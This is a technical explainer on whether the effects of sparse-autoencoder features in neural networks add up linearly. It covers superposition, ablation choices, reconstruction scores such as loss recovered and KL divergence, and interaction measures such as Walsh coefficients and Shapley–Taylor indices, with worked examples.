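# How much of a neural network's behaviour do linear combinations of sparse features explain?

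## Features, sparse dictionaries and two assumptions of linearity

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and computes another. In a language model, each layer computes one such vector, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). An activation usually has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute internally, have therefore looked for better units. One widely used tool is the sparse dictionary, a large set of learned directions. Adding together a few of these directions approximates the activation on any one input.

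A dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly as a sum of features even if the network's behaviour is not the sum of the effects each feature has alone. Explanations that list the features behind an answer often rely on the separate assumption that these effects add up, as do attempts to steer a model by adjusting several features at once.

### Directions and superposition

The starting idea is that a network represents a property of its input by a direction in the space of activations. In a well-known example from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form. If two true features (variables that the network itself uses) have strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂, they appear in the activation as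 x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. A feature's strength may be a very complicated function of the input, as when the feature is whether a text is about cats. The claim of linearity is only that, once the network has computed this strength, it adds the result to the activation along a fixed direction.

Elhage and colleagues showed in a small experiment that a network can represent more features than an activation has entries, even though a space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions. They trained a network to compress a list of true features x into fewer dimensions with h = Wx and then reconstruct it with x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the synthetic inputs, each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1.

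With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the features were zero. When they were almost never zero, the network represented the two most important features in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% zeros it represented four features, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A larger version with 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved much the same way. Without the ReLU, the network never represented more features than it had dimensions. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear what carries over to real networks.

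Packing has a price. The directions are no longer perpendicular, so one active feature looks like a faint trace of several others, which is called interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make the price exact. Suppose a later layer reads feature i by taking the inner product of the activation with a probe vector pᵢ. It then gets

Σⱼ zⱼ ⟨pᵢ, wⱼ⟩,

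where zⱼ is the strength of feature j and wⱼ its direction, and every term with j ≠ i is interference. If at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions suffice to store them, provided the decoder may be nonlinear. Reading them back linearly is dearer: on the order of k² log m dimensions suffice, and Garg and colleagues prove that one cannot do much better. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is the sense in which superposition is cheap.

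Interference in a linear probe is a sum with one term per feature, so the features' effects still add up. The ReLU that filters out this interference is nonlinear, so their effects may not add up after it.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

Researchers do not know the true features of a real language model, so they train a second, smaller model to propose some. The standard choice is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder computes a list of strengths z from the activation h, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation ĥ:

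z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Wz + c = c + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₙwₙ

Training sets the matrices E and W and the offsets b and c. The columns w₁, …, wₙ of W are the directions of the n learned features, and n is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. The training objective is to make

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖wᵢ‖

small. The first term punishes poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most strengths to zero, with λ setting the balance. Many newer SAEs swap the ReLU for a rule that keeps only the strongest features, but the decoder stays the same.

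The product dᵢ = zᵢwᵢ is the contribution of feature i, the vector that it adds to the reconstruction. Whatever the dictionary misses is the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ. Putting the two together gives

h = c + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ + e.

This equation holds for any dictionary, even a bad one, because e contains whatever the dictionary leaves out. It is informative only when few contributions are nonzero and e is small. An e of small length can still have a large effect on the network's output, so researchers also report loss recovered, which is the share of the increase in loss from deleting an activation that is avoided by inserting ĥ instead. The objective also doesn't force learned features to match true ones.

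*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) treats the SAE as the one-layer case of a crosscoder. A crosscoder computes a single set of feature strengths from several layers l, z = ReLU(Σₗ Eˡhˡ + b), and reconstructs each layer from those strengths, ĥˡ = Wˡz + cˡ. Each feature therefore has one strength on a given input but a separate direction at every layer.

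### Removing a feature

To learn what a feature does, researchers intervene on it. The simplest form of ablation subtracts the feature's contribution dᵢ from the activation h and runs the rest of the network (the downstream computation) on the edited vector. Ablating a set S of features gives h − Σᵢ∈S dᵢ, which leaves everything else in h unchanged, including the reconstruction error. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this form and also ablates random sets of the same size as a control. Researchers then compare a readout before and after the ablation. A readout is a single number that represents the behaviour of interest, such as the gap between the model's scores (logits) for two possible answers. Some studies track more than one number. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), for example, records the change in an image encoder's output at every token.

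The size of a feature's contribution is a poor guide to its effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical importance score ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large as the first. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their aggregate results, so it does not show how common the pattern is.

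We can set a feature's strength to any reference value r, not just zero, which makes the edit (r − zᵢ)wᵢ. Setting r = 0 gives zero ablation, and setting r to the feature's average strength over some collection of inputs gives mean ablation. Much of the argument over this choice concerns larger components, such as whole attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between token positions). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to think of zero as a neutral state for these components. Zeroing one can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean ablation partly for that reason, and partly because it deletes only what varies across the chosen prompts and keeps what they share, such as general grammar.

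Substituting the mean can also cause problems. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes the mean separately at each token position, over 20,000 samples, and notes that only the longest prompt reaches the last position. The mean there is that prompt's own value, so substituting it removes nothing. The same paper defines optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that least harms the model's performance.

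Zero seems a less arbitrary reference for a sparse feature than for an attention head, since the feature is off on most inputs. On those inputs, mean ablation makes the edit +rwᵢ, which adds a little of the feature instead of removing it. The mean is better suited to a feature that is on for nearly all inputs. Every effect is relative to some reference, and if the downstream computation is nonlinear, a different reference can change how well two effects add up as well as how large each one is.

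### Two assumptions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions, drawn from one set that serves all inputs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) states this as a postulate: f(x) = Az(x), where f(x) is the model's vector for input x, the columns of A are the fixed directions, and z(x) lists their strengths, of which at most K are nonzero. A headline about Djokovic crushing Nadal in a Wimbledon final might activate features for tennis, each of the two players, England and a lopsided win, and leave nearly all others at zero. Most of the hypothesis's content comes from sparsity, because with more directions than dimensions, almost any vector can be written as some weighted sum of them.

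SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different features, and a broad feature in a small SAE often splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. Both facts give reason to doubt that there is a single true dictionary. Peng and colleagues argue that they are compatible with one, and that larger SAEs recover more of it. In their tests on two embedding models (models that turn a whole text into one vector), about 70% of the features recovered by SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs. This is decent evidence that learned features are more stable than is often thought, but the tests covered only the vectors, not what a network goes on to do with them.

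The linear interaction assumption is that the network's nonlinear steps act on each feature roughly separately. For a ReLU, this would mean that applying it to a sum of contributions gives about the same result as applying it to each contribution and adding the results. The assumption is not exactly true, because ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, while ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1. It is an open question how large the error is for the features and inputs that occur in practice. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this error using compact proofs, which are short formal guarantees of how well a model performs.

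The prompt "The first letter of January is" shows how the first assumption can hold while the second fails. For the model to answer, an attention head has to attend from "is" to "January" and copy the first letter to the position of "is". The activation there contains the letter J only after the head acts. Suppose that a crosscoder reconstructs the activations at both positions without error, using a "January" feature at "January" and, after the head acts, a "J" feature at "is". The linear representation hypothesis then holds perfectly for this prompt, but the list of features does not explain why the J appeared. That depended on attention combining a request for a first letter at one position with the name of a month at the other, through an operation close to multiplication.

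For two features, the question comes down to one formula. Let h be an activation without the contributions d₁ and d₂, and let g(h) be the readout that the network produces from it. Is it true that

g(h + d₁ + d₂) − g(h) = [g(h + d₁) − g(h)] + [g(h + d₂) − g(h)] ?

If so, the two features are additive for that readout on that input, and any gap between the two sides is an interaction. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, ask the same question about larger sets of features. They point out that a linear decoder does not answer it, because later computation can make effects strengthen or cancel one another. The two sides are guaranteed to agree exactly if the readout has the form g(h) = k + v·h over the activations in question, for a fixed number k and a fixed vector v. Real language models contain attention, nonlinear units and normalisation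 layers that rescale the whole activation by its overall size, so their readouts are not guaranteed to have that form.

Superposition alone can break the equality. For the pairs of opposite directions in the toy experiment, with the offset set to zero, the network's estimate of the first feature is ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Switching on the first feature alone raises the estimate from 0 to 1, and switching on the second alone leaves it at 0. Switching on both also leaves it at 0, although the separate effects sum to 1. This failure adds little to the network's average error because two sparse features are seldom on together, so the effects do add up on typical inputs.

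In the January case, the failure occurs on exactly the inputs that matter. As an idealisation, let the readout be 1 if the request and the month are both present and 0 otherwise, with h now covering both token positions. If we start with neither feature, adding one leaves the readout at 0 and adding both raises it to 1, so the separate effects explain none of the joint effect. Starting from the full prompt and removing features gives the opposite error. Removing either feature lowers the readout by 1, and so does removing both, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

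A smooth network is nearly linear over short enough distances, so the effects of small pushes along several feature directions nearly add up. Results from Guo and colleagues give some idea of how far this range extends. They steered models by adding a multiple of one feature's direction and compared the result with a prediction from the readout's gradient at the unedited activation. For small pushes, the two matched almost exactly. At a push scaled to the feature's largest observed strength, the prediction still had the right sign in nearly all cases, but at five times that size it was off by more than half for most features. They moved only one feature at a time, so their test cannot show whether the effects of two features add up at any of these sizes.

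## What it means for a dictionary to explain a model's behaviour

Claims that a dictionary captures what a model does rest mostly on one experiment. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation h at one layer with the reconstruction ĥ, and run the rest of the model. If the output hardly changes, they infer that the reconstruction contains the information needed to produce it. The experiment tests all the features at once, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether their separate effects sum to the combined effect.

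### Scoring a whole reconstruction

The simplest score leaves the output aside. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation over the dataset. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and a dictionary that always returns the mean scores 1.

FVU counts an error of a given length the same in every direction, whether or not later layers use that direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the 50 features with the largest ablation effects in each of nine language models and splits each feature's contribution into a part along the first principal component (the direction in which activations vary most) and a part perpendicular to it. In GPT-2, removing only the perpendicular parts did 97.5% as much damage, summed over the features, as removing the whole contributions. The lowest figure among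 the nine models was 71%, for Llama-3.1-8B. A dictionary can therefore improve its FVU by accurately reconstructing a direction that matters rather little for prediction.

The other scores use the model's output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Let L be the loss of the intact model, L_rec the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_ref the loss when a fixed reference vector, usually zero, replaces the activation. Then

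loss recovered = 1 − (L_rec − L) ÷ (L_ref − L).

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 nats, the reconstruction raises it to 3.3, and zeroing the activation raises it to 11.0. The reconstruction increases the loss by 0.3 nats, compared with 8.0 for zeroing, so it recovers 96% of the loss.

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Say the intact model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first candidate is the right one. The loss is the same, although the second and third candidates have changed places. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks up such changes. For a distribution P from the intact model and Q from the model with the reconstruction, one version of it is

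Σₜ Q(t) log(Q(t) ÷ P(t)),

summed over all tokens t, which comes to 0.17 nats here. The extra sensitivity is not always welcome. Some shifts among wrong answers may be noise that no one needs to explain, while a change in how a model is confidently wrong could be exactly what a researcher is after.

A fourth score expresses the damage as lost training compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) objected that zeroing an activation is so destructive that even poor dictionaries recover most of the loss. They proposed finding how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the loss L_rec, and dividing that by the compute used to train the real model. If loss fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.05, for example, the 10% rise from 3.0 to 3.3 would correspond to 1.1⁻²⁰, or about 15%, of the original compute, although the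 same reconstruction scores 96% on loss recovered. When they inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, they recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The compute figure requires a fitted curve of loss against compute, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial model. It can also mislead, because a large model with a damaged layer may not behave like a smaller, undamaged model with the same average loss.

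### What zero does to the scores

Loss recovered depends heavily on the reference. In the worked example, suppose that replacing the activation with its mean, instead of zero, gives a loss of 5.0, which is 2.0 nats above the original model's loss. The reconstruction still raises the loss by 0.3 nats, so the score for the same dictionary drops from 96% to 85%.

The low end of the scale moves further. A dictionary with no active features can still output its constant offset c. If c equals the mean activation, the loss is 5.0, and the dictionary recovers 75% of the loss against the zero reference while representing nothing about the input. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues make this point about their own scores. They consider the mean the better-justified reference but kept zero so that their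 scores could be compared with earlier work.

They also published Gemma-7B's losses when different parts of it are zeroed. The intact model's loss on their data was 2.54. These losses show that a percentage means little without its denominator. The table gives the scores, calculated from their figures, for a reconstruction that would add 0.1 nats to the loss wherever it was inserted. The residual stream is the running sum of layer outputs, and an MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token position separately.

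| Activation replaced | Loss when zeroed | Loss recovered if the reconstruction adds 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 30.36 | 99.6% |
| Residual stream, layer 27 | 12.45 | 99.0% |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 26.11 | 99.6% |
| MLP output, layer 20 | 2.69 | 31% |
| Attention output, layer 20 | 2.57 | −233% |

Zeroing the residual stream destroys almost everything the model has computed, so nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Most single MLP and attention outputs can be removed with little effect on average, so the same increase in loss there gives a much worse score. Scores can also exceed 100%, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues found for attention outputs at layer 27, where replacing the activation with its mean lowered the loss. They attributed this to a mismatch between their text and the text Google had trained the model on.

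Changing the reference doesn't affect the ranking of dictionaries for the same activation in the same model, because it only stretches and shifts the scale. But it matters for comparisons across layers, models and papers, and for any claim that a high percentage shows that little is missing.

### Scores of recent dictionaries

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's second large release of dictionaries, reports the increase in loss and FVU instead of the percentage of loss recovered. It covers SAEs trained on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The increase in loss was consistently larger for residual-stream SAEs than for MLP and attention-output SAEs, while FVU was roughly the same for all three. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, working with older models, had found that residual-stream SAEs scored much higher on loss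 recovered. The two results are compatible because the denominator of loss recovered is much larger for the residual stream, so a larger increase in loss can still give a higher percentage.

The standard benchmark, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), still measures loss recovered against a baseline in which the activations are set to zero. It applies eight tests to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Loss recovered rose with the size of the dictionary and with the number of active features per token, but it was a poor predictor of results on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features in nested groups, scored below several other designs on loss recovered but did best at keeping separate concepts in separate features. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good trade-off between sparsity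 and fidelity is necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEBench results for Gemma-2-2B in which loss recovered runs from 0.982 to 0.997. In one set of runs, cutting the training data to a hundredth lowered the score only from 0.997 to 0.995. However, these SAEs used between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 active features per token, which is hardly sparse given that an activation in Gemma-2-2B has only 2,304 entries. Karvonen and colleagues note that principal components, which are just a rotated set of axes, reconstruct every activation perfectly if all of them are active. At the opposite extreme, they note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per input could also reconstruct perfectly, by storing a separate feature for each activation, but would explain nothing.

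SAEs can do fairly well with far fewer active features. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) gives FVU for SAEs on twelve image encoders, with about 30 features active per token. FVU ranges from 0.03 to 0.215, so the best dictionaries miss 3% of the variance and the worst about a fifth. FVU is much lower on outlier tokens, whose activations are unusually long, and for these tokens it is 0.002 or less in six encoders. Because FVU averages squared lengths, a few very long vectors can affect it strongly.

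Reconstruction scores are at least repeatable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four close variants of one SAE design from three random starts each and checked which SAEBench scores could distinguish the variants. Only seven of 34 could do so with any confidence, and four of these were reconstruction scores. Two other scores measure how the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on activations changes when a set of features is ablated. With sets of 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would rank an untrained dictionary above a trained one.

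A good score on loss or KL divergence, even a repeatable one, doesn't show that a dictionary has found the directions the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. Inserting the frozen versions' reconstructions worsened loss and KL divergence only modestly more than inserting those of ordinary SAEs. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points matched ordinary ReLU SAEs, and sometimes beat them.

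### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A more drastic control is to replace the trained network with a random one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version was the model before any training. In others, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights. Each SAE had 32 active features. As a further control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of token embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input), drawing new noise each time a word occurred.

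Explained variance was broadly similar for the trained and random networks, and often far lower for the noise control. At least in the larger models, trained and random networks also had broadly similar scores for how well a second language model could describe what each feature responds to. The random networks had learned nothing about language, but the dictionaries could pick up structure in the text itself. However, features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while features in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers.

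Heap and colleagues point out that loss recovered makes sense only for a trained network, because a random network predicts text terribly with or without the reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues instead tried a normalised KL score, equal to 1 minus the ratio of the KL divergence caused by the reconstruction to the divergence caused by zeroing the activation. SAEs on a trained Pythia-1B scored much higher than SAEs on an untrained one, even though the trained model's reconstructions changed the output more in absolute terms. An untrained model's predictions are already nearly random, so zeroing its activations does little damage that a dictionary could undo.

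The two studies agree more than their titles might suggest. A low FVU can come from the text and the architecture alone, so it is weak evidence about learned computation. A small change in the output is better evidence, if the model had some behaviour that a poor reconstruction would disrupt.

### From a good reconstruction to additive effects

It is tempting to go from these scores to a claim about single features. In the notation used earlier, with g for the readout and dᵢ for the contribution of feature i, the argument runs:

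1. Inserting the reconstruction leaves the readout nearly unchanged, so g(ĥ) ≈ g(h).
2. The reconstruction is a sum of contributions, ĥ = c + d₁ + … + dₙ.
3. Therefore the readout is nearly a sum of single-feature effects, g(h) ≈ g(c) + [g(c + d₁) − g(c)] + … + [g(c + dₙ) − g(c)].

The first premise is an empirical claim, and a high average doesn't guarantee that it holds for the readout of interest. In the worked example with the zero reference, a reconstruction could add 10 nats of loss on one token in every hundred, leave the other 99 untouched, and still recover 98.75%. If the behaviour under study occurs on the affected token, the premise is false for that behaviour. Researchers can check this by measuring g(ĥ) and g(h) directly on the relevant prompts.

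The second premise holds by construction for any SAE, good or bad, so it is no evidence about the network.

Even if a dictionary reconstructs an activation perfectly as a sum of features, the network's output need not be a sum of separate effects of those features. For example, suppose the features are the entries of the activation themselves. The activation is the sum of its entries, each along its own axis, so the reconstruction is perfect and loss recovered is 100% against any reference. But if the readout multiplies two entries together, the output is not a sum of separate effects of the entries.

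The premises imply only that g(h) ≈ g(c + d₁ + … + dₙ), where all the feature contributions are still inside g. Writing the output as a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, requires a further condition, such as a readout of the form k + v·h. A reconstruction score can't establish that condition because it is measured with all the features at their usual strengths, whereas additivity concerns what happens when some are present and others are not. With 50 active features, there are 2⁵⁰ such combinations, or about a thousand trillion, and the reconstruction experiment tests only one of them for each input.

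Reconstruction error and interaction can therefore vary independently. A toy readout shows all four combinations of large and small values. The readout is g = a + b + s·a·b + u, where a and b are the strengths of two features, s sets how strongly they interact, and u is something in the activation that the dictionary misses. Both features have strength 1, and c is zero.

| Effect of the error | Interaction | Readout from the full activation | Readout from the reconstruction | Sum of separate effects |
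|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (u = 0.1) | None (s = 0) | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Small (u = 0.1) | Strong (s = 2) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Large (u = 2.1) | None (s = 0) | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Large (u = 2.1) | Strong (s = 2) | 6.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

A list of features and their separate effects is a nearly complete explanation when the error is small and there is no interaction. This is the only case in which the argument's conclusion is true. When the error is small but the interaction is strong, the reconstruction score is excellent, but the list accounts for half the readout, as with the prompt about the first letter of January. When the error is large and there is no interaction, the dictionary has a poor reconstruction score, but the effects of its features still add up exactly. Something close to this could happen at a model's last layer, where each logit is a linear function of the activation,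 apart from a final normalisation step. When the error and the interaction are both large, the list misses the interaction as well as whatever the dictionary left out.

In both mixed cases, the full activation gives 4.1 and the separate effects add up to 2.0, so comparing only those two numbers can't distinguish a missing feature from an interaction. The readout from the reconstruction can, because in this toy example the error adds its own effect and does not interact with the features.

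An additive explanation still needs a good reconstruction. Even perfectly additive effects sum only to the readout from the reconstruction, so if g(ĥ) is far from g(h), the sum misses part of the behaviour. But fidelity and additivity need separate tests, and SAEBench tests only fidelity. Some of its eight tests change several features together, but none compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. In the two tests that Chanin found inadequate, the readout is a linear classifier applied directly to the activation. The classifier's score before thresholding is always additive, regardless of what the network itself would do with the edited vector.

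The ablations in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* give weak evidence that real losses do not add exactly. If they did, the damage from separately removing two perpendicular parts of a feature's contribution would sum to the damage from removing the whole contribution. Totalled over 50 features, the sum was within 2% for GPT-2, 12% too high for Pythia-6.9B and 12% too low for Llama-3.1-8B. Overshoots for some features can cancel undershoots for others in these totals, so the mismatch for a single feature may well be larger. The ablations also tested two parts of one feature's contribution, not two features, and split the contribution along a direction chosen for its variance.

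## What an interaction between two features is

Four runs of a network are enough to measure how two features interact on one input. A researcher records the readout g with both features present, with each one alone, and with neither. The interaction is the second difference:

Δ₁₂g = g(both) − g(first) − g(second) + g(neither).

The second difference is the gap between the two sides of the additivity equation. It also equals [g(both) − g(second)] − [g(first) − g(neither)], which is the change in one feature's effect when the other is present. Its value is the same whether we add the two features to an activation that lacks them or remove them from one that has them. For the prompt about the first letter of January, the separate effects fell short of the joint effect when the features were added and overshot it when they were removed, but the second difference is 1 in both cases.

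### Synergy and redundancy

Suppose two features each contribute 0.8 to a neuron's input when present, and the readout is the neuron's output. Call the contributions a and b. The table compares a neuron that outputs 0 until its input passes 1 with a neuron whose output can't rise above 1.

| Neuron | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
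| Capped: min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.6 |

The interaction in the threshold neuron is synergy, because neither feature produces any output alone and together they produce 0.6. In the capped neuron it is redundancy, because either feature alone brings the output most of the way to the maximum and the other adds only 0.2. The two interactions have the same size and opposite signs because, for contributions that are never negative, min(1, a + b) equals a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1), and the sum a + b has no interaction.

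Ablating one feature at a time is misleading for both neurons. In the capped neuron, each ablation lowers the output by only 0.2, so both features look unimportant, although removing both lowers it by 1. In the threshold neuron, each ablation lowers the output by the full 0.6, so each feature seems responsible for the whole output.

A negative second difference means redundancy only if the separate effects are positive. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) scored pairs of inputs to a model that predicts house prices. When the predicted price was below average, the separate effects were negative and the pair interactions positive. The inputs were still substitutes, since having both lowered the predicted price by less than the sum of their separate effects. They also scored pairs of words in film reviews. In a review promising that aficionados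 "won't be disappointed", the interaction due to negation made up 78% of the total change in the sentiment score.

The definition extends to larger sets. If B is a set of features and T is the set of other features that are present, the difference for B is

Δ_B g(T) = Σ_{C⊆B} (−1)^{|B|−|C|} g(T ∪ C),

where |B| is the number of features in B. For three features, this is the second difference of two of them with the third present, minus their second difference with it absent. Take a majority vote, a readout that is 1 if at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. With the third feature absent, the other two are synergistic and their second difference is 1. With it present, either one is enough, and their second difference is −1. The third difference is therefore −2.

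### Splitting a readout into orders

A second difference describes one pair against one background of other features. To describe K features at once, we need a summary of the readout over all 2ᴷ subsets. Let uᵢ be 1 if feature i is present and −1 if it is absent. There is exactly one way to write the readout as

g = c₀ + Σᵢ cᵢuᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + (terms with three or more features).

The products of the u's form the Walsh basis. The constant c₀ is the average readout over all subsets. Each cᵢ is half of feature i's average effect over all settings of the other features, and each cᵢⱼ is a quarter of the pair's average second difference. In general, the coefficient for a set of r features is their average r-th difference divided by 2ʳ.

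The Walsh basis is useful because its terms are orthogonal. If every subset is equally likely, any two different products are uncorrelated, so the variance of the readout is simply the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out c₀. For the two neurons,

threshold: g = 0.15 + 0.15u₁ + 0.15u₂ + 0.15u₁u₂

capped: g = 0.65 + 0.25u₁ + 0.25u₂ − 0.15u₁u₂.

In the threshold neuron, each of the three terms contributes 0.15² = 0.0225 to the variance, so the interaction accounts for one third of it. In the capped neuron, the interaction also contributes 0.0225, but the separate effects contribute 0.0625 each, so the interaction's share is 0.0225 ÷ 0.1475, or about 15%. Ma and colleagues call the share of variance from all terms above first order the additivity residual, and estimate it by switching subsets of features on and off.

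A large interaction can therefore account for a small share of the variance. Suppose we add to the threshold neuron's output an unrelated feature that raises the readout by 2 whenever it is present. This feature contributes 1 to the variance, so the interaction's share falls from 33% to 2%, although the interaction hasn't changed. A small residual means that a sum of separate effects predicts most of the variation, but some interactions may still be large. The residual also doesn't distinguish synergy from redundancy, because squaring the coefficients removes their signs.

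Averaging over backgrounds can also make pair terms disappear. For the majority vote, the second difference of any pair is 1 on one background and −1 on the other, so its average is zero. The expansion is

g = 0.5 + 0.25(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) − 0.25u₁u₂u₃,

with three quarters of the variance in the separate effects, none in pairs and one quarter in the triple. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, give the same warning about combinations of mutations in proteins, where zero pairwise interaction doesn't rule out interactions among three or more. The additivity residual does catch this case, since it includes all the higher orders.

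Poelwijk and colleagues show that several measures from different fields are versions of this transform. Biochemists usually measure interactions against a single reference, the natural protein, while the Walsh coefficients average over all backgrounds. Poelwijk and colleagues suggest that the average may be the most informative for describing a biological system. For a language model, the choice depends more on the purpose. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing two features from a particular prompt needs the second difference with all the other features left in place. The average includes subsets with half the features missing, which may put the model in states that ordinary text never produces.

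Averages do have a practical advantage when measurements are noisy. The single-reference expansion computes the interaction of r features as an alternating sum of 2ʳ readouts, so their independent errors add up. For ten features, the result is 32 times as noisy as one readout. A Walsh coefficient averages over all 2ᴷ readouts, so it is less noisy than one readout. *SPEX* (2025), which searches for interactions in language models, works in the Walsh basis partly for this reason.

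### Two ways to assign credit

Researchers often want a score for each feature and each pair, even when larger groups of features also interact. Two well-known sets of scores extend the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Each member receives the average amount they add when they join, taken over all the orders in which the members could join.

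Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley–Taylor index divides the total change, g(all) − g(none), among single features and small groups. In the version for pairs, each feature's score is the effect it has alone, g(i) − g(none). A pair's score is an average over all orderings of the features. For each ordering, the index takes the pair's second difference with only the features before both of them present. The scores always add up to the total change, and the pair scores include any interaction among three or more features. If the readout is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, with each x equal to 1 or 0, each feature gets 1 and each pair gets c/3.

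Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, ask a different question, which is what short formula best predicts the readout for subsets of the features. The scores E are the coefficients that minimise

Σ_S μ(S) · [g(S) − Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≤ℓ} E_T]²,

where ℓ is the largest group allowed and μ(S) is the weight on subset S. Faith-Shap requires an exact match for the empty and full sets. For a subset of s features out of K, it uses a weight proportional to 1 ÷ [C(K, s) · s · (K − s)], where C(K, s) is the number of subsets of that size. This puts most weight on subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. Equal weights on all subsets give a different index, Faith-Banzhaf, which makes the same predictions as the Walsh expansion cut off at order ℓ. It loses the guarantee that the scores add up to the total change.

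With only two features, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give the same scores for singles and pairs. The threshold neuron gets 0 for each feature and 0.6 for the pair, and the capped neuron gets 0.8 for each feature and −0.6 for the pair. The two methods differ on the majority vote of three. Shapley–Taylor gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3, since no feature has an effect alone. Faith-Shap gives each feature 1/3 and each pair 0, because the best-fitting formula that allows pair terms sets them to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider it reasonable to say that a majority vote is all interaction. That is true of what happens when features are added starting from none, but a sum of single effects predicts most of the variation across subsets.

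Tsai and colleagues give a starker example, with 11 people working on a task. A person working alone earns nothing. A group of two or more earns 1 per person, minus a penalty p for every pair in it. When p = 0.2, the full group earns 0. Shapley–Taylor scores every person and every pair at 0, although most smaller groups earn something. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to calculate a group's earnings.

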